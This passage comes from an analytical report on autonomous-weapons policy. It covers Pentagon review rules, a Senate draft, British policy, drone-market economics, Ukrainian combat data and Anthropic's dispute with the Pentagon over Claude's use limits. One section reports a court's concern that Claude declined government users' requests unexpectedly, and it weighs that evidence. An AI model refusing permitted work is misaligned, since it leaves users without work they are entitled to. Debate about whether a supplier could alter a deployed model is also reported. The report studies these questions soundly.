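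The second review comes before troops receive the weapon. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. By then, the officials should have evidence instead of plans. Testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, its operators need training and clear controls, and lawyers must have completed a full review. In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the process, except for the legal review.

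Several kinds of weapon don't need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as a Javelin missile
- supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles, crewed or uncrewed, against sudden or massed attacks, such as a Phalanx gun
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

A drone that starts searching for trucks by itself when its link fails would normally need both reviews. The process is therefore strictest where the operator has the least chance to intervene, which is sensible. Officials must also consider the human role before engineers build anything, when changes are cheapest.

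The main weakness of the directive's review process is that the reviewers decide for themselves what level of judgement is appropriate. The directive sets no minimum time for a supervisor and no maximum area for a search. The reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and they depend on evidence from a testing system whose independent oversight office has lost most of its civilian posts. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could also change the review process.

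### The Senate's draft for 2027

Congress could write parts of the directive into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from simply rewriting them. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft's autonomy provisions mostly follow a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them, according to the Arms Control Association.

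The draft repeats the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then says more about what a system must provide:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. The committee wants to encourage autonomous weapons as well as regulate them, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

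A strict reading of the list could rule out a drone that attacks without a link, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control. That would be a much tighter rule than the directive. Under a looser reading, the drone must have these functions only while the link works, and a timer might count as a way to end the attack. The Pentagon would have a strong reason to prefer the looser reading, since armies want autonomous drones mainly for when the link fails. Congress could settle the matter by stating whether supervision must continue until impact.

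Even under the loose reading, the demand for records could give investigators evidence they lack in cases like the reported quadcopter attack near Bakhmut. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own memory, so designers would have to transmit the data during the flight or protect a recorder well enough to survive the blast.

None of this is law yet. The June text is one committee's draft, and the Senate and the House can change or remove any of it in later negotiations. Lawmakers were still weighing other provisions of the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun.

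### British policy

Britain also avoids a fixed threshold for human involvement. The defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A British drone could therefore search for targets without a communications link if its limits were suitable. That is hard to reconcile with a minister's statement that there "must be a human in the loop".

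At the September meeting, the British delegation welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". Britain's wording already resembles the Geneva phrase, but it uses "involvement", which is weaker than "control" because a person who only receives information about an attack could be involved in it without being able to change anything.

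## How control requirements and unpredictability shape the market

The law leaves much of the human role undefined, so armies and their suppliers settle many of the details in contracts. Cautious buyers demand more testing and narrower approval because they cannot be sure how a weapon will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Jamming and pilot shortages push the same buyers towards weapons that depend less on people.

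### What autonomy is worth to a buyer

CSIS puts success rates in Ukraine at roughly 15 percent for manually controlled drones and 75 percent for self-navigating ones. At those rates, an army could pay five times as much for each self-navigating drone without spending more per success. If autonomy brought only half that gain, raising the rate to 45 percent, the army could still pay three times as much. It would also need fewer pilots, whom a depleted brigade may find harder to replace than drones.

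Reliable prices for autonomy software are scarce, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain goes to the makers. The Insider's *General AI* gives a price of $10,000 to $11,000 for the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone from Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy (formerly Swift Beat), but that covers the whole aircraft, not just the software.

Ukrainian front-line units also buy some equipment themselves, exchanging electronic points for drones, radios and jammers in a marketplace inside Delta, the military's battlefield management system. They lose the most when a link fails, and they have good reason to avoid a drone that mistakes them for Russians. They have less reason to spend extra points on protecting residents on the other side of the front line, so that protection depends more on rules set by higher authorities.

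### One drone with several settings

A maker can sell the same aircraft to cautious and impatient buyers by letting them choose how much it does alone. The Hornet's software compares the camera picture with reference images of military equipment, ranks what it finds and proposes a target for the operator to confirm. But The Insider also reports that a Hornet that loses contact "selects a target and attacks it on its own". If so, the drone would need approval for each strike only while its link works.

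If the Hornet works this way, it violates Ukraine's stated policy whenever it picks a target itself. But the article's description may be imprecise. The Hornet locks on at an average of 300 to 500 metres, so the article may partly be describing a drone that finishes an attack its operator has already chosen.

Even an optional autonomous mode can slow a weapon's sale in the United States, because it normally triggers the Pentagon's two senior reviews. A maker can avoid the reviews by leaving the mode out or by selling the weapon for the defensive uses that the directive exempts.

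The Air Force's drone wingmen show how companies present supervised autonomy to a cautious buyer. Anduril's YFQ-44A went into production in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. Shield AI's software for the aircraft includes independent monitors that keep its flight within preset limits and produce logs for legal reviewers. In February, Collins Aerospace's software flew a rival aircraft for four hours under an operator's command.

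The Air Force can change the software without changing the aircraft, which gives it more power over these suppliers than a buyer who must scrap both. The monitors and logs may also make legal review easier, though the Lieber Institute warns that proprietary algorithms remain hard to validate fully under jamming, when the Air Force would need them most.

### Interceptors and Ukraine's combat data

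Autonomy is easiest to sell for shooting down drones, because the target has nobody aboard and the sky is a simpler environment than a road. Perennial Autonomy also makes the Merops, an interceptor that detects, tracks and destroys aerial targets. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shaheds from 83 to 91 percent in six months, so about 90 out of 1,000 would now get through instead of 170. Interceptor drones are only one layer of Ukraine's air defence, so they cannot explain all of the improvement.

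Ukraine has opened its combat data to manufacturers in much the same order, beginning with aerial targets. Brave1 Dataroom, a platform built with the American software company Palantir, focuses on detecting and intercepting them. By May 2026 more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models. In August the defence ministry said that Ukrainian companies had gained access to a broader platform, Avengers Labs, with about 5 million labelled frames. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences and individual infantry soldiers.

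A cabinet resolution provides the legal basis for training drone software on combat data. According to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*, manufacturers can train models on constantly updated photos and videos without direct access to sensitive databases. Fedorov, then defence minister, described the arrangement with foreign companies as an exchange in which the companies improve their models and Ukraine gets better weapons sooner.

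Combat data from Ukraine should make the software more predictable there, but it can't do the same for a war in a desert or a jungle. Training on combat data gives buyers elsewhere a reason to test a drone, but it doesn't replace the testing. The pictures of infantry in the data also help companies build software that recognises people, and the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

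### What failures do to orders

Some suppliers have lost business because of failures. After the Navy's drone-boat accidents in 2025, Reuters reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Wall Street Journal reported later that year that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius loitering munitions in 2024 because some had crashed or missed their targets.

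In both cases the customer dropped or paused one product and kept buying autonomous systems. Anduril's fighter drone went into production despite the company's record with the Altius. Judging each product separately is reasonable if a company's products share little software, but a buyer needs to find out whether they do.

ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that such discoveries happen earlier. The maker would have to show that the system is robust, explainable and open to human oversight, and list its known failures, training data and proper uses. ARI argues that a programme gains supporters once it is under way, and that adding oversight becomes much harder once troops depend on a weapon.

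The proposal would give buyers useful information while they can still decline to buy. But the certificate would also have to cover software updates, which would delay those updates.

### A single American command for drones

The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys drones, mainly to get more of them sooner. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of one manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

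*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable set in a memo of 30 November. Officials are to discuss the command's proposed acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

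A single large buyer could require every maker to provide the same logs, stop functions and limits on area and time. The mission statement that Vincent quotes instead calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and for winning the "cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than one's own. It does not mention human judgement, though Directive 3000.09 would still apply to whatever the command buys.

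The 2027 budget request would similarly increase total funds for research, development and testing by 63 percent while cutting the Pentagon's independent test office by two-thirds. Buyers would have to assess more new weapons with less independent evidence.

### Why Anthropic refused

The clearest conflict between a supplier's limits and a buyer's demands is over Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

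Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February 2026 that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but that such weapons may prove critical to national defence (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

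The argument is persuasive for a general-purpose model, which can fail in ways that even its makers don't expect. It applies less to autonomous weapons as a whole, since Phalanx guns and Harpy munitions use much narrower software, and a small drone can recognise a truck without a model like Claude. Anthropic's refusal therefore matters most for software that plans attacks or directs many weapons.

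The refusal also doesn't apply to a great deal of targeting work. ARI cites reports that American forces used Claude inside the Maven targeting system during the 2026 war with Iran. Anthropic's terms allow this if people make the decisions. But software can narrow the choices those people see, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't guarantee careful human judgement.

### The government's reply

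Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits.

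Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the claim about an approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

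If that account is right, it is the government's best point, because a crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time to call a software company. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a part in operational decisions and says its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

The fear of sabotage has less support. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence against Anthropic's statement that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company also cannot see how the military uses Claude or enforce its limits on that use by technical means. This weakens Michael's case, but it also means the limits would do little against a customer who ignored them.

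The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more worried about refusals built into the model. It noted that Claude had declined government users' requests more than once, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority said operations could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

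A military buyer has good reason to test for this, because an unexpected refusal is also unpredictable behaviour. However, the refusals in the California case are weak evidence about military use. A public health agency encountered them while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### What the refusal cost and where the case stands

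On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and in early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they took full effect, could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts. Trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to rebuild products that contained Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer depend on a single provider.

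The courts have since reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August the California court struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

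On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It ruled that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

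For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Hegseth's wider ban on contractors has no force. The government had already retreated from that ban in court, where its lawyers said that the designation at issue in California would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, they said it would not even stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

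In its prospectus, Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning alone shows little about how likely the harm is. The warning about the Pentagon is more informative than most, because Anthropic had already lost business when it gave the warning.

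Investors have less information about the companies that make the weapons themselves. Many makers of autonomous drones are privately owned and do not have to publish such warnings, so outsiders can't easily compare the cost of refusing a military contract with the cost of a drone that fails.

### What other AI suppliers accept

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that signs one gives up the right to forbid a lawful use, whatever it thinks of the technology.

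OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He apologised after the message leaked. His remark, made in anger about a rival, is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's measures work. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic because they disagreed with the government's treatment of the company.

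A contract on Anthropic's terms would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they were legal. An "any lawful use" contract would restrict the Pentagon only by law and by its own policy. No American law requires a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, so this clause lets it decide the human role almost entirely for itself.

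The government can reply that this is how it should be, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. That is a good argument against letting a supplier interfere in particular operations, but a weaker one against a supplier's refusal to sell, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

### The European Defence Fund

The European Union uses its funding rules to limit some autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation, adopted in 2021, excludes from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out strikes against humans.

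The exclusion covers only strikes against people, so a project for an interceptor that attacks drones can still receive money. A drone that attacks trucks is harder to classify, because a truck usually has a driver. The regulation requires only the possibility of control, so a weapon with a setting for human approval might qualify even if an army later used it without approval, unless the reviewers insisted on more. The regulation also allows funding for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

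Applicants must assess their own projects for ethical problems, and the European Commission screens the projects before it signs a grant. The Commission can withhold the money, so the rule is easier to enforce than a promise about future use. The rule does not govern what armies buy or stop a member state from paying for the same weapon out of its national budget, so a company that expects to fail the screening can look for money elsewhere.

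### A chip worth a few hundred dollars

Restrictions on components are harder to enforce. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that robots and cameras also use. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* reports that it costs a few hundred dollars and that investigators have found similar computers in other Russian weapons. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry reported.

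At that price, computers for 1,000 drones cost several hundred thousand dollars. Even if resellers doubled the price, an army could easily afford them. A manufacturer can refuse to supply a known weapons maker, but it can't track every computer through a chain of distributors, and the computers work without further help from the manufacturer.

Restrictions may still raise prices, delay deliveries and make large orders risky. They work less well on the component that lets a cheap drone choose its own target than on equipment that is rare, expensive or dependent on the maker's support.

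### Which constraints bind

| Constraint | Effect so far | How buyers can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund rule | Bars this fund from paying for the excluded weapons | Use national budgets |
| Pentagon's senior review | Adds two approvals for many autonomous weapons | Waive it in an urgent case, or change the directive |
| Anthropic's refusal | Cost the company military business; no autonomous weapon is known to have been stopped | Choose another supplier |
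| "Any lawful use" clause | Led to Anthropic's exclusion when it refused | Suppliers can decline the contract |
| Ukraine's rule that an operator chooses each target | Unclear; the Hornet may select targets after losing its link | Let the drone continue without a link |
| Nvidia not selling to Russia | Did not keep its computers out of Russian drones | Buy from resellers |

The "any lawful use" clause has the best-documented effect, and it removes limits on autonomy. The European rule is the firmest of those that restrict autonomous weapons, because the Commission controls the funding that applicants seek. The Pentagon's review formally has similar force, but outsiders can't easily tell how often it changes a design.

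A supplier's refusal would have more effect if every capable supplier also refused, or if the buyer could not replace the product. Neither was true of Claude. The Pentagon called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but moved most of its work to other models within about three months.
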